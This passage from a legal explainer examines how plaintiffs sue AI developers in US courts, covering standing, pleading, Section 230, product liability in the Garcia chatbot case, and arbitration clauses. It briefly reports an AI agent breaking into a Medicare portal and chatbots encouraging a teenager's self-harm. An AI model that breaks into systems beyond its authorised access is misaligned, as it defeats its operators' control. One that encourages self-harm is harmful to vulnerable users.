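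Justice Clarence Thomas objected to the whole approach because, in his view, violating a right that belongs to a particular person had always been enough to allow a lawsuit. He noted that the first American copyright law, in 1790, let authors collect damages without proving any loss. The majority worried that Congress could then let anyone sue over anything, and gave the example of a law entitling every American to $100 from any business that pollutes anywhere in the country. A federal law that paid every American $100 when an AI developer skipped a required safety test would fail for the same reason.

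### A wrong score that no one has used

Suppose a company's AI model rates 10,000 renters, and a programming error marks them all as likely to miss payments. The company sends 2,000 of the scores to landlords and stores the rest. After *TransUnion*, the 8,000 renters whose scores the company stored cannot get damages in federal court. They could ask for a court order to correct the scores, but only if the company was likely to send them out soon.

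Those of the 2,000 who lost a flat or paid a bigger deposit have lost money, which counts as a concrete injury. Those who got the flat anyway would have to rely on the comparison with defamation. The U.S. Supreme Court did not insist on an exact match, and accepted that "potential terrorist" was close enough to "terrorist". But "likely to pay late" is a much milder label. A Match Score of 2.5 out of 5, like those that Eightfold allegedly gives job applicants, is milder still and looks more like an opinion.

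Automation can make damage to reputation harder to show. The *TransUnion* plaintiffs also argued that the company had shown their alerts to the firms that printed its letters. The majority replied in a footnote that defamation generally requires that someone read the document, not that it was "merely processed". If an employer's software discards everyone who scores below 3 without any person seeing the scores, a rejected applicant would do better to rely on the lost chance of a job than on damage to her reputation.

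The law is less clear when a stored score is discriminatory. Thomas asked whether openly taking several points off a person's credit score because of his race would count as an injury. The majority did not answer him directly, but it cited discriminatory treatment as a real harm that Congress can allow people to sue over.

People who don't know about their scores are in a particularly weak position. The Court noted that many of the 6,332 would first learn of their injury when they received a cheque for it, so they could not claim to have worried about an alert they didn't know about. The Court left open whether someone who knew and suffered distress as a result would have standing. Secrecy can therefore protect a company both by keeping people from finding out that it scored them and by denying them an injury they could have claimed if they had known.

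The Eightfold plaintiffs also argue that the company denied them their right to see and correct the information it held about them. The *TransUnion* class made a similar claim because TransUnion had left the alerts out of their credit files and disclosed them in separate letters. The majority treated this as a complaint about format and rejected it for everyone except Ramirez, because there was no evidence that anyone else had even opened the letters. An applicant who received nothing has a better case, but she would still need to show that the missing information had consequences. She might argue, for example, that she could have corrected a mistake before another employer saw it, but that is hard to show before she has seen the report.

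Courts have applied *TransUnion* to the training of AI models. Two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI for allegedly stripping authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training ChatGPT on them. In November 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the case because the sites had not shown that ChatGPT had given anyone a stripped copy. A few months later, another judge of the same court let the news site The Intercept pursue a similar claim against OpenAI. He thought the harm resembled ordinary copyright infringement, which can occur without publication.

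### Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone

Many worries about AI concern what a model might do in future. The main precedent on future harm is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad without showing probable cause against each one. They feared that the government would intercept their calls and emails to foreign contacts.

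The Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because a future injury must be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on five things happening first. The government had to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than its other powers, persuade a special court to approve its procedures, succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages, and catch the plaintiffs' own messages among them. Even if each step had a 50 per cent chance, independent of the others, all five would happen only about 3 per cent of the time.

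A hospital that wants to stop a developer from releasing a model with strong hacking skills would face the same problem. The hospital would be harmed only if a criminal got past the model's safeguards, chose it over other tools, picked that hospital and broke in. The Court was particularly reluctant to assume what people outside the case would choose to do. Buying better security would not give the hospital an injury to sue over either, because the Court did not let the *Clapper* plaintiffs create an injury by spending money on precautions.

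The rule has some flexibility. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged sometimes accepting a "substantial risk" of harm, including one that leads people to take reasonable precautions. In 2010, for example, it let alfalfa farmers sue because genetically engineered crops might contaminate theirs and they would have to pay for testing. *Clapper* also concerned national security, where federal judges are especially reluctant to interfere, and a suit against a private developer would not raise that concern in the same way. If criminals had already used a model to break into a dozen similar hospitals, another hospital would have a much stronger case.

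That would help the hospital get an injunction, but probably not damages. In *TransUnion*, the U.S. Supreme Court found persuasive the argument that a risk alone cannot support a claim for damages. It gave the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him if he crashes into her, but not if she gets home safely.

She would have no negligence claim in a state court either, whatever its rules on standing, because a negligence plaintiff must prove harm. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) draws on this rule to explain why courts mostly react to AI harms after they happen. The patient whose AI-written summary left out her penicillin allergy has no claim if a pharmacist notices the allergy in time, even though the software firm was just as careless as if she had taken the drug.

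There are practical reasons for this rule. Damages are meant to put people in the position they would have been in without the injury, and someone who escaped injury is already in that position. If everyone exposed to a risk could sue, courts would also have to value millions of injuries that never happened. The police can still fine the reckless driver, because a public authority does not need a victim to act. Likewise, a regulator with the right powers can order a developer to fix a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone, but a private plaintiff usually has to wait until someone is hurt.

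The rule hinders enforcement less where accidents are common. If an AI tool misses 1,000 allergies and pharmacists catch 990 of them, the ten injured patients can still sue over the same flaw. The rule matters most when the first accident could be a catastrophe.

Lawyers have looked for ways round the need for physical harm. Some states let people exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of regular medical checks before they fall ill. Customers can also argue that they lost money by paying more for a product than they would have if they had known about a hidden danger, even if the danger never materialises. If a developer advertised its chatbot as safe for children, a subscriber might sue for overpayment, though the claim would be worth only part of the subscription price.

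### When the only loss is money or distress

Losing money is enough for standing, but often not for a negligence claim. Under the economic loss rule, a careless defendant generally does not have to pay for financial loss that does not result from injury to the plaintiff's body or property. In 2015 a gas storage site near Los Angeles began leaking, and the leak lasted almost four months. Thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. Courts fear that if businesses could recover such losses, their suppliers and the suppliers' employees would sue too, with no obvious limit on who could claim.

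AI accidents could easily produce losses of this kind. If a coding agent brings down a payment network for a day, thousands of shops lose sales but nothing they own is damaged. Most would probably have no negligence claim against the agent's developer. The network would usually have to rely on its contract with the developer. If the agent deleted the network's data, the network might argue that this was property damage, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

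The rule has exceptions. Accountants and others who carelessly give false information can be liable to people they knew would rely on it. In 1979 California's highest court let a restaurant sue a builder for business it lost because of slow work on its premises, partly because the builder could easily have foreseen the loss. The rule also does not stop claims for fraud or under statutes meant to prevent financial harm. A rejected job applicant can therefore seek lost wages under discrimination law, but would struggle to recover them from a software developer that was merely careless.

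Plaintiffs also struggle to recover for distress alone. States differ, but many require that the defendant's carelessness caused a physical impact on the plaintiff or put her in immediate physical danger. In 1997 the US Supreme Court applied a similar test under the federal law on injuries to railway workers. It ruled that a worker who had breathed in asbestos on the job, and who feared cancer but had no symptoms, could not recover for his fear.

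Relatives who sue over their own distress face additional limits. In 1989 the California Supreme Court rejected the claim of a mother who arrived after a car hit her son and found him bloody in the road. It held that a close relative must be present at the injury and aware that it is happening. A father who discovers months later that a chatbot encouraged his daughter to starve herself would probably fail that test. His daughter could sue for her own illness. If she died, he could bring a wrongful death claim, as families have done in the chatbot cases.

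A user who becomes anxious or delusional after months of conversation with a chatbot has a harder case than one who is physically injured. She could allege that the developer inflicted distress intentionally or recklessly, but she would have to show that its conduct was outrageous, and a design mistake is not enough. Victims of sexual deepfakes are better placed because privacy law has long allowed compensation for humiliation.

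Statutes can override these limits, though not all do. Federal employment law allows some damages for distress when an employer discriminates intentionally. But in 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that a deaf and legally blind woman could not recover for distress after her physiotherapy provider refused her a sign-language interpreter, because the discrimination laws that bind organisations receiving federal money do not allow such damages. Most American hospitals receive federal money, so a patient whom a hospital's algorithm treats worse because of a disability may be unable to claim compensation under those laws unless she also loses money or suffers physical harm.

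### Why some plaintiffs prefer state courts

Article III does not bind state courts, and many of them are more willing than federal courts to hear a plaintiff whose only injury is a violation of her rights. North Carolina's highest court held in 2021 that someone with a statutory right to sue need not show any further injury. In Illinois, a mother sued the theme park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint without the consent that the state's biometric privacy law requires. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that she did not have to show any other harm. The Illinois law also covers scans of facial geometry, so it is useful against companies that collect facial data to train AI systems. It provides damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

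State courts can also hear many claims under federal law, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the defendant moves such a case to federal court and then shows that the plaintiff has no concrete injury, the federal judge must normally send it back. Thomas suggested that *TransUnion* might be a "pyrrhic victory" for the company, since state courts could become the only place to bring these class actions, and defendants would be unable to move them to federal court. The news sites that sued OpenAI could not turn to state court, because only federal courts hear copyright cases.

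Other state courts have been stricter. Ernesto Limon applied for a job at Circle K, a chain of convenience stores, and later sued it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over the wording of its background-check form. A federal court found that he had no concrete injury, so he tried a California court, which reached the same conclusion in 2022. In Illinois, an appeals court declined to follow *Spokeo* in a 2019 case under the same act about card numbers on receipts, but the state's supreme court required a concrete injury in a similar case in 2025. Legislatures can also set this condition, as in California's companion chatbot law, which lets people sue only if they have suffered an injury in fact.

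### Which AI disputes reach federal judges

Yu and Hutson studied which AI harms federal courts deal with. In April 2026 they searched GovInfo, the government's free online archive, for judges' written opinions that used terms such as "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. They found 727 and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute, dating from 2006 to 2026.

The researchers developed categories by reading opinions in batches of ten, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest. They checked its labels on a random sample of 50. Agreement was 0.86 for the subject of the dispute and 0.94 for the parties and AI systems involved, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

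| Subject of the dispute | Opinions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI used in the lawsuit itself | 217 | A party files AI-written documents |
| Intellectual property | 135 | Authors sue over the training of a model |
| Consumer protection | 86 | A company exaggerates what its AI can do |
| Data protection | 43 | An app scans faces without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | A ride-hailing company ignores its model's warning of an assault |
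| Discrimination and equity | 22 | Software allegedly screens out older job applicants |
| Competition | 18 | A large platform allegedly uses AI to shut out rivals |

The largest group of opinions has nothing to do with enforcing the law against AI companies. Individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 of the remaining 342 opinions, companies in 138, and government bodies in only 21. Companies were the defendants in 265. More than half of the opinions with corporate plaintiffs involved intellectual property, often because one AI company had accused another of copying its product.

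Thirty-seven opinions involved class actions. Of these, 25 included consumer protection claims, 16 privacy claims and nine tort claims, with some including more than one type. In data protection cases, people affected by AI sued its owner more often than its user (26 opinions to 14). In discrimination cases, they sued the user more often (14 to seven). This may be partly because a job applicant usually knows which employer rejected her.

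Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Two groups of incidents had no clear counterpart among the court categories. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems made up 261 incidents, or 26 per cent, and another 84 concerned large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence, which often harm the public as a whole more than any one plaintiff. Discrimination and unequal performance accounted for 147 incidents but only 22 opinions. By contrast, intellectual property accounted for 135 opinions, while the nearest incident category contained two incidents.

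The study concludes that which cases reach a decision depends less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing law recognises. The rules on injury make that plausible, because a copyright owner or someone whose face an app has scanned can point to a statute with fixed damages, whereas a near miss gives nobody a claim. But the study does not count how many cases failed for lack of an injury, so it cannot show how much standing explains the gap between the harms AI does and the cases courts decide.

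Some of the gap also comes from how the researchers sorted the material. The database groups incidents by what went wrong, while the court categories follow the legal claim. If a faulty medical model injures a patient, the database might record a safety failure, and the study would probably label the resulting opinion "harmful conduct". The 261 incidents therefore can't be read as 261 harms for which nobody sued. Only one person matched the two sets of categories. "Harmful conduct" is also a loose label, since it includes a company's complaint that another business had used its AI service without paying.

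The search will have missed cases in which the judge wrote "algorithm" or "automated decision system" instead. It also counted opinions rather than lawsuits, so a long lawsuit could appear several times and one that settled early might not appear. The study's percentages need care because its table divides each subject's count by 469 opinions, although the counts add up to 559. The most important omission is the state courts, where ordinary injury claims often begin, including several of the suits over suicides that families blame on chatbots. Many privacy claims that would fail in federal court for lack of a concrete injury also begin in state courts.

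## Getting past the first motions without seeing inside the system

A plaintiff who can show an injury still has to reach discovery before she can demand the developer's documents, and the developer will usually move to dismiss the case before then. To defeat that motion, she must describe what the company did wrong. Often the only record of it is in the company's own files, so she needs those files to write a complaint convincing enough to reach discovery.

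### How much detail a complaint needs

For 50 years, federal judges dismissed a complaint only if no set of facts the plaintiff could prove would support her claim. The US Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Phone and internet customers had accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They could show that the companies had not competed, but had no direct evidence of an agreement, and each company might have had its own reasons not to compete. The Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face". It worried that the cost of discovery would otherwise push companies into settling weak cases.

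*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended the rule to all federal civil cases. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that the attorney general and the head of the FBI had approved harsh treatment of detainees because of their race and religion. The Court ruled against him, five to four, and described two steps for judges. A judge first sets aside statements that merely assert a legal conclusion, then assumes that the remaining facts are true and asks whether they make it plausible, not just possible, that the defendant broke the law.

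Suppose a tenant sues the maker of a screening tool that turned her down for a flat. If she alleges only that the tool discriminates against Black applicants, the judge ignores the allegation because it is a conclusion. But she might add that the rejection came within a minute, that she met all the landlord's published criteria, and that a housing charity sent in matched applications and found that the tool refused Black applicants twice as often as others. A judge could infer discrimination from those facts even though she has never seen the model.

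A plaintiff can also allege some things she does not yet know. Federal rules let lawyers allege facts that discovery will probably support, as long as they identify which facts those are. Lawyers do this with the phrase "on information and belief", which the applicants suing Eightfold used about their location data. The federal appeals courts that cover New York and California accept such allegations when only the defendant has the relevant facts, or when other facts make the suspicion reasonable. But the plaintiff still has to give the judge a reason to believe the allegations.

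A plaintiff who claims fraud must also set out who said what, when, where, and why it was false, which is difficult if software shows every customer something different. In *Ledesma v. Hismile*, customers accused a seller of teeth-whitening products of using faked before-and-after pictures on social media. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2025 but allowed the customers to refile most of their claims. According to *what particularity is required* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, the case was one of the first to deal with advertisements that an algorithm varies from user to user. A chatbot's answers vary even more, so someone who wants to sue over a misleading answer should keep a copy of it.

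Plaintiffs can sometimes get facts through discovery before a judge decides whether their complaint is sufficient, because a motion to dismiss does not automatically stop discovery in federal court, though many judges will pause it if the defendant asks. A group of authors accused the software company Databricks of training a language model on their books. The judge dismissed their case, then let them file a new complaint with evidence they had obtained in discovery. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors’ AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in April he found this version sufficient. Even one surviving claim can therefore help plaintiffs, since the documents they get for that claim may support others.

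### What plaintiffs can find out from outside

Chat logs are the best evidence that most users have. Parents who have sued OpenAI over a child's death, for example, have quoted what ChatGPT wrote. A log shows that the model gave an answer, but not why it gave it or whether the developer had seen similar answers in testing.

People rejected by an algorithm have no conversation to quote, but they can sometimes infer from the timing that software made the decision. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. The judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, but in July she accepted the timing as support for his allegation that software had made the decision.

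Plaintiffs can also test a system themselves. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce them. That might matter at trial, but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to take the examples at face value. In 2025 the judge let most of the newspaper's case continue. Testing is much harder when the system is not public. A job applicant cannot buy access to an employer's screening tool, and by the time she sues, its maker may have changed it.

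Developers publish useful evidence too. A system card, which a developer releases with a model, describes the model's tests and known weaknesses. If it reported that the model's safeguards weakened in long conversations, a family could cite it to show that the developer knew of the danger. Three authors who sued Nvidia, the chipmaker, relied on the company's description of the training data for some of its models, a collection that included pirated books. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026), the judge found it plausible that one named model had trained on their books. He also let them pursue claims about "unidentified models", so they did not have to name every model before discovery.

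This kind of openness carries a legal risk for the company. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) warns companies that plaintiffs may treat ambitious public statements about safety as the standard of care and then argue that the company failed to meet it. Och, who practises at a large corporate law firm, recommends policies that a company can show it follows. A more cautious company might publish less, but disclosure laws limit that option. In March 2026, xAI failed to get a court to block a California law on the disclosure of training data, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*.

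Incident reports can fill some of the gap when companies or governments release them. OpenAI's account of how its agent broke into the Medicare portal would help a plaintiff more than anything she could have learned from the server logs. Employees may know even more. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of pages of internal documents, which lawyers later used in lawsuits over the effects of social media on teenagers. An employee of an AI company who wants to do the same has limited protection. California's SB 53 covers certain staff who report catastrophic risks to public authorities or to responsible people within the company, but doesn't mention disclosures to plaintiffs' lawyers.

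### Two class actions with different results

In 2026 the federal court for northern California ruled on two proposed class actions about consumer AI products. One failed because the plaintiffs could not say what the AI had done to them, while the plaintiffs in the other could measure its effect on them.

The first, *Thele v. Google*, concerned Gemini, Google's AI model. Two users alleged that Google had once asked people to opt in to Gemini's features in its email, chat and video-call services, but later switched them on by default. They claimed that Gemini was therefore tracking their private communications and "could have" picked up financial, medical and employment information. On 7 July Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case for lack of standing because the users had not shown a concrete injury. "Most importantly, plaintiffs have not alleged that their own data has been impacted," she wrote,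 as quoted in Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

Wise pointed out that the plaintiffs had not noticed any targeted advertisements, personalised suggestions or other changes that might have come from their data. She also refused to consider an injunction, because the plaintiffs could end the risk by switching the feature off. She gave them 21 days to amend their complaint. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, concludes that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do.

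That demand is reasonable when users can see what the tool did. Software that reads email in the background may leave them nothing to see, so the rule gives a company the most protection when its product is hardest to observe. Plaintiffs could still look for a suggestion that Gemini could have made only by reading a particular message. Californians can also ask large companies for the personal information they hold about them, including inferences, and an incomplete reply might itself help support a complaint.

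The second case, *Kahn v. Anthropic*, was about the price of a subscription. Anthropic sells its Claude models to individuals through a Pro plan at $17 to $20 a month and two Max plans at $100 and $200. It advertised the Max plans as giving "5x" or "20x more usage than Pro". Those multiples applied to each five-hour session, but Anthropic also set weekly limits, which did not rise in proportion. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one Claude model, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times as much usage a week as Pro, and the $200 plan, at ten times the $20 Pro price, gave six times as much.

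Karl Kahn's lawyers made almost all the allegations in his original complaint, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), on information and belief, but they needed no internal documents for the central facts, which were on Anthropic's website and customers' screens. Kahn found that one full session on the top plan could use 15 per cent of his weekly allowance, so about seven such sessions would exhaust it. Another customer complained of using half the allowance by the third day.

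Anthropic replied that it had disclosed the limits. An asterisk next to "more usage" on a main sales page led to a qualification. The company also told the judge that the subscribers were ignoring what its promises said, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. On 6 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let the main claims proceed. He wrote in the *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, available from Justia, that because customers pay by the month, they could reasonably expect five or 20 times as much usage each month. Under California law, he could reject a claim of deceptive advertising at this stage only if the advertisement itself made deception impossible to prove. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic因Claude Max“5倍20倍用量”宣传被诉 美国法院裁定需应诉* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, he thought the explanation of the weekly limits was too far from the main sales page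 to settle the matter.

Tse dismissed some claims, with permission to amend them. One of California's consumer statutes covers only people who buy for personal use. Kahn's fellow plaintiff, Solomon Smith, had given enough detail to show that he did, but Kahn had not. Unlike the Gemini plaintiffs, Kahn can fix this easily, because he knows what he used Claude for.

The ruling suggests that suits reach discovery most easily when customers can compare an advertised quantity with what they received, which nobody outside the company can do for a claim such as "we do not train on your messages". The ruling does not establish that Anthropic deceived anyone, and subscribers who feel short-changed need legal protection from AI far less than some other people do.

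### *Garcia* and the claim that a chatbot is a defective product

Even a detailed complaint will fail if the law gives the defendant a complete defence. Developers' two main defences to claims about harmful conversations are that a chatbot is not a product and that its output is speech protected by the First Amendment. A federal judge considered both in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the companion-chatbot case that the family of the 14-year-old brought in 2024.

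Megan Garcia filed the suit in Florida that October, eight months after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. He had started using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023, just after his fourteenth birthday. He became attached to several chatbots based on a television series. Garcia alleged that he withdrew from his family, left his school basketball team and had romantic and sexual conversations with the chatbots. According to her complaint, he was talking to one of them moments before he died, and it urged him to come home to it.

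She sued the start-up, its two founders and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive business practices. She argued that the start-up had designed the app to seem human and to keep children talking, had not properly checked users' ages, and had failed to warn parents.

The company's first defence relied on an old distinction between objects and ideas. Two people had needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue the publisher under product liability law, because their complaint was about the book's ideas, not its paper and binding. The court distinguished earlier cases about aeronautical charts, which it thought were more like a compass. A chatbot resembles both, since it produces words, as a book does, but is also equipment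 that its maker has designed to behave in certain ways.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her claims about the ideas expressed in it. This distinction can be hard to apply when a child experiences a design feature only as words, such as a chatbot's tendency to declare its love for the child.

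Character Technologies' second defence was free speech. It compared its app to songs and games, whose makers have defeated claims that their works caused a suicide. It argued that users have a right to receive the chatbots' words, whether or not a machine has a right to say them. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but would not hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. Courts have usually protected songs and games because a person was expressing something through them.

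That reasoning has weaknesses. People choose how to train a model, and the First Amendment protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. If output were not speech, a government could ban chatbot output that criticises it. A court could avoid that result by treating the output as speech and still holding a developer liable for careless design, just as fraud and defamation are unlawful even though people commit them with words.

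Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted distress on her but let most of the case go forward, including the claims against Google. A trial was due in November 2026, but in January of that year the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had brought similar cases in other states, on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and it does not bind other judges, though lawyers cite it often.

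K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that plaintiffs now focus their claims on a system's guardrails, default settings, marketing and crisis procedures, and less on individual answers. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the ChatGPT death cases, framed their claims this way. This framing helps plaintiffs avoid the free speech defence and gives them a reason to request design documents and test results in discovery.

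Judges have disagreed about similar arguments over social media. In October 2023, a California state judge handling hundreds of cases about teenagers' addiction rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim go ahead. A month later, the federal judge overseeing parallel cases considered the platforms' features individually and allowed product claims about some of them, such as weak parental controls. The difference may matter less to an injured teenager than it seems, because negligence does not depend on whether an app is a product. But she then has to prove that the company was careless, for which she needs its internal documents.

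The free speech defence is still unresolved. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the suit of a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

Someone who sues over a chatbot's defamatory output faces a different problem, because she has to show that the output was a statement of fact. Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. His case survived a motion to dismiss in January 2024, but he lost in May 2025. The judge ruled against him partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer.

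### Why Section 230 may not cover chatbots

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, has protected internet companies from many lawsuits. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about his neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not the network.

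Section 230 still ends many cases at the first motion. In 2026 a group sued Google over "pig butchering" apps, which criminals use to gain victims' trust and steal their money through fake cryptocurrency investments. The plaintiffs argued that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe. A California judge dismissed the case under Section 230 but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

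Section 230 gives a chatbot's developer weaker protection because it covers only liability for other people's information. Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider. When a model composes a new answer, it is hard to name an author other than the developer. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*.

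Some AI products fall between the two. A search engine's AI summary may repeat a false sentence from someone else's website. Character.AI users write the descriptions that give its chatbots their personalities. A user of an image generator may upload a photograph and ask for a sexual version, but the model draws it. The developer's case for immunity is probably strongest when the model only repeats what a person wrote, and weakest when the model itself added the harmful part. A social network that only hosts the finished deepfake can still claim the older protection.

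### Terms of service that keep customers out of court

A company may be able to avoid all these arguments if the plaintiff accepted its terms of service. Many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to arbitration, in which someone the parties appoint, rather than a judge, decides the case. They usually add a class waiver, a promise to bring claims only as an individual. Arbitration is often cheaper and quicker than a trial, but it generally allows less discovery, offers few grounds for appeal and happens in private, so one case seldom helps the next plaintiff.

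The leading case is *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion joined a class action after AT&T charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. At the time, California's courts generally refused to enforce class waivers when a company had allegedly cheated large numbers of consumers out of small sums. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode the state's rule. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer doubted that any rational lawyer would take the Concepcions' case for a share of $30.22.

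Two years later the Court enforced a class waiver against merchants who had accused American Express of breaking antitrust law, even though suing alone would cost a merchant more than it could win. A merchant could recover at most $38,549, but the expert evidence would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. Many claims about opaque algorithms are also likely to cost more to bring than they could recover, and a class waiver stops users from sharing the cost of the experts.

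AI companies have made different choices about this. Their standard terms for American consumers in 2025 sent most disputes to the following places.

| Company | Where most disputes went |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Individual arbitration, unless the user opted out within 30 days |
| Microsoft | Individual arbitration |
| Anthropic | Courts in San Francisco |
| Google | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
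| Meta | Courts in northern California |
| xAI | Courts in Texas; arbitration under terms from early in the year, according to xAI |

Google's and Anthropic's terms help explain why the Gemini and Claude disputes were in open court. A similar complaint by a ChatGPT subscriber might have gone to an arbitrator.

Arbitration clauses do not usually bind people who never agreed to them. That includes most rejected job applicants with a claim against a software vendor, patients whose hospital uses an AI tool, victims of a shooting, and anyone who appears in a deepfake without having an account. It also includes some companies, such as the insurer Nippon Life, which has sued OpenAI to recover the cost of dealing with meritless court filings that someone wrote with ChatGPT's help, according to K&L Gates. Children can generally cancel their contracts, and states differ on whether a dead user's agreement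 binds relatives who sue for wrongful death. Since 2022, federal law has let people with sexual harassment or sexual assault claims reject arbitration clauses they accepted before the dispute arose. Attorneys general can sue regardless of what a company's customers have signed.

### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

Even customers may not be bound by the terms if the company did not show them clearly. xAI lost on this point twice in 2026. Austin Skaggs, who used its Grok chatbot, accused the company of passing private queries to third parties and sued on behalf of everyone in the United States who had entered a query on its website. xAI asked to move the case to Texas under its forum clause, which specifies the courts that may hear a dispute. A forum clause restricts plaintiffs less than an arbitration clause, because a class action can continue in the new court.

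On 13 August Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused. According to PPC Land, the sign-up page she examined had a black background and four buttons for creating an account. Beneath them was a line for people who already had one, then an empty space, and at the bottom grey text saying that anyone who continued was agreeing to xAI's terms. Freeman thought new users would stop reading at the line about existing accounts, since it did not apply to them. The notice on the chat page was also at the bottom, far below the box where people typed, and its links were not underlined.

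In October Judge Wise, who had dismissed the Gemini case, applied similar reasoning to arbitration. Devin Rose had paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, xAI's chatbot subscription, and alleged that xAI charged him for three more months when he could not work out how to cancel. He wants to represent other subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. xAI argued that he had agreed to arbitrate when he created a free account in March 2025. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that Wise found the notice on the sign-up page not conspicuous enough to bind him.

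Companies can easily avoid such defeats in future. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that xAI could have put the notice above the buttons or required a second click. A compulsory checkbox would probably have been enough, but it would not cure every defect. The same article describes *Trimble v. Entrata*, in which tenants had ticked a box to accept the terms of a website for paying rent. In August 2026 a federal appeals court still refused to send their case to arbitration, because the company had reserved the right to change the terms at any time without telling them. Under Maryland law, this meant that the company's own promise to arbitrate did not bind it.

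Plaintiffs who admit that they saw the terms are in a much worse position. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York because Grok had made sexual images of her at other users' request. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) reports that her complaint included claims of defective design and failure to warn. In June 2026 a judge there enforced the Texas forum clause after she conceded that she had seen xAI's terms. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026), from Mealey's, reports that a judge refused the following month to delay the transfer while she challenged it in a higher court.

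xAI has also sued St. Clair in Texas for breaking its terms by suing in New York, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports. A woman with no account would have had no such contract to break, although the images could have been identical. People who use a chatbot for something harmless may thus be giving up a choice of court for an injury that has nothing to do with their own use. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four other people who say that Grok made sexual images of them. xAI has asked for that case to move to Texas too.

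ChatGPT subscribers accused Microsoft of raising the price of their subscriptions by forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Microsoft asked the judge to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration under OpenAI's user terms, as Riley (2025) explains in *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*. A company can sometimes use the arbitration clause in a contract it is not a party to, most often when the plaintiff's claims depend on that contract. The subscribers replied that Microsoft had no right to use OpenAI's clause.

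In 2026 the judge kept the ChatGPT subscribers' case against Microsoft out of arbitration but, more importantly, dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. At a hearing in April, Microsoft had called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative, as Miller (2026) reports in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*.

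### Thousands of arbitrations at once

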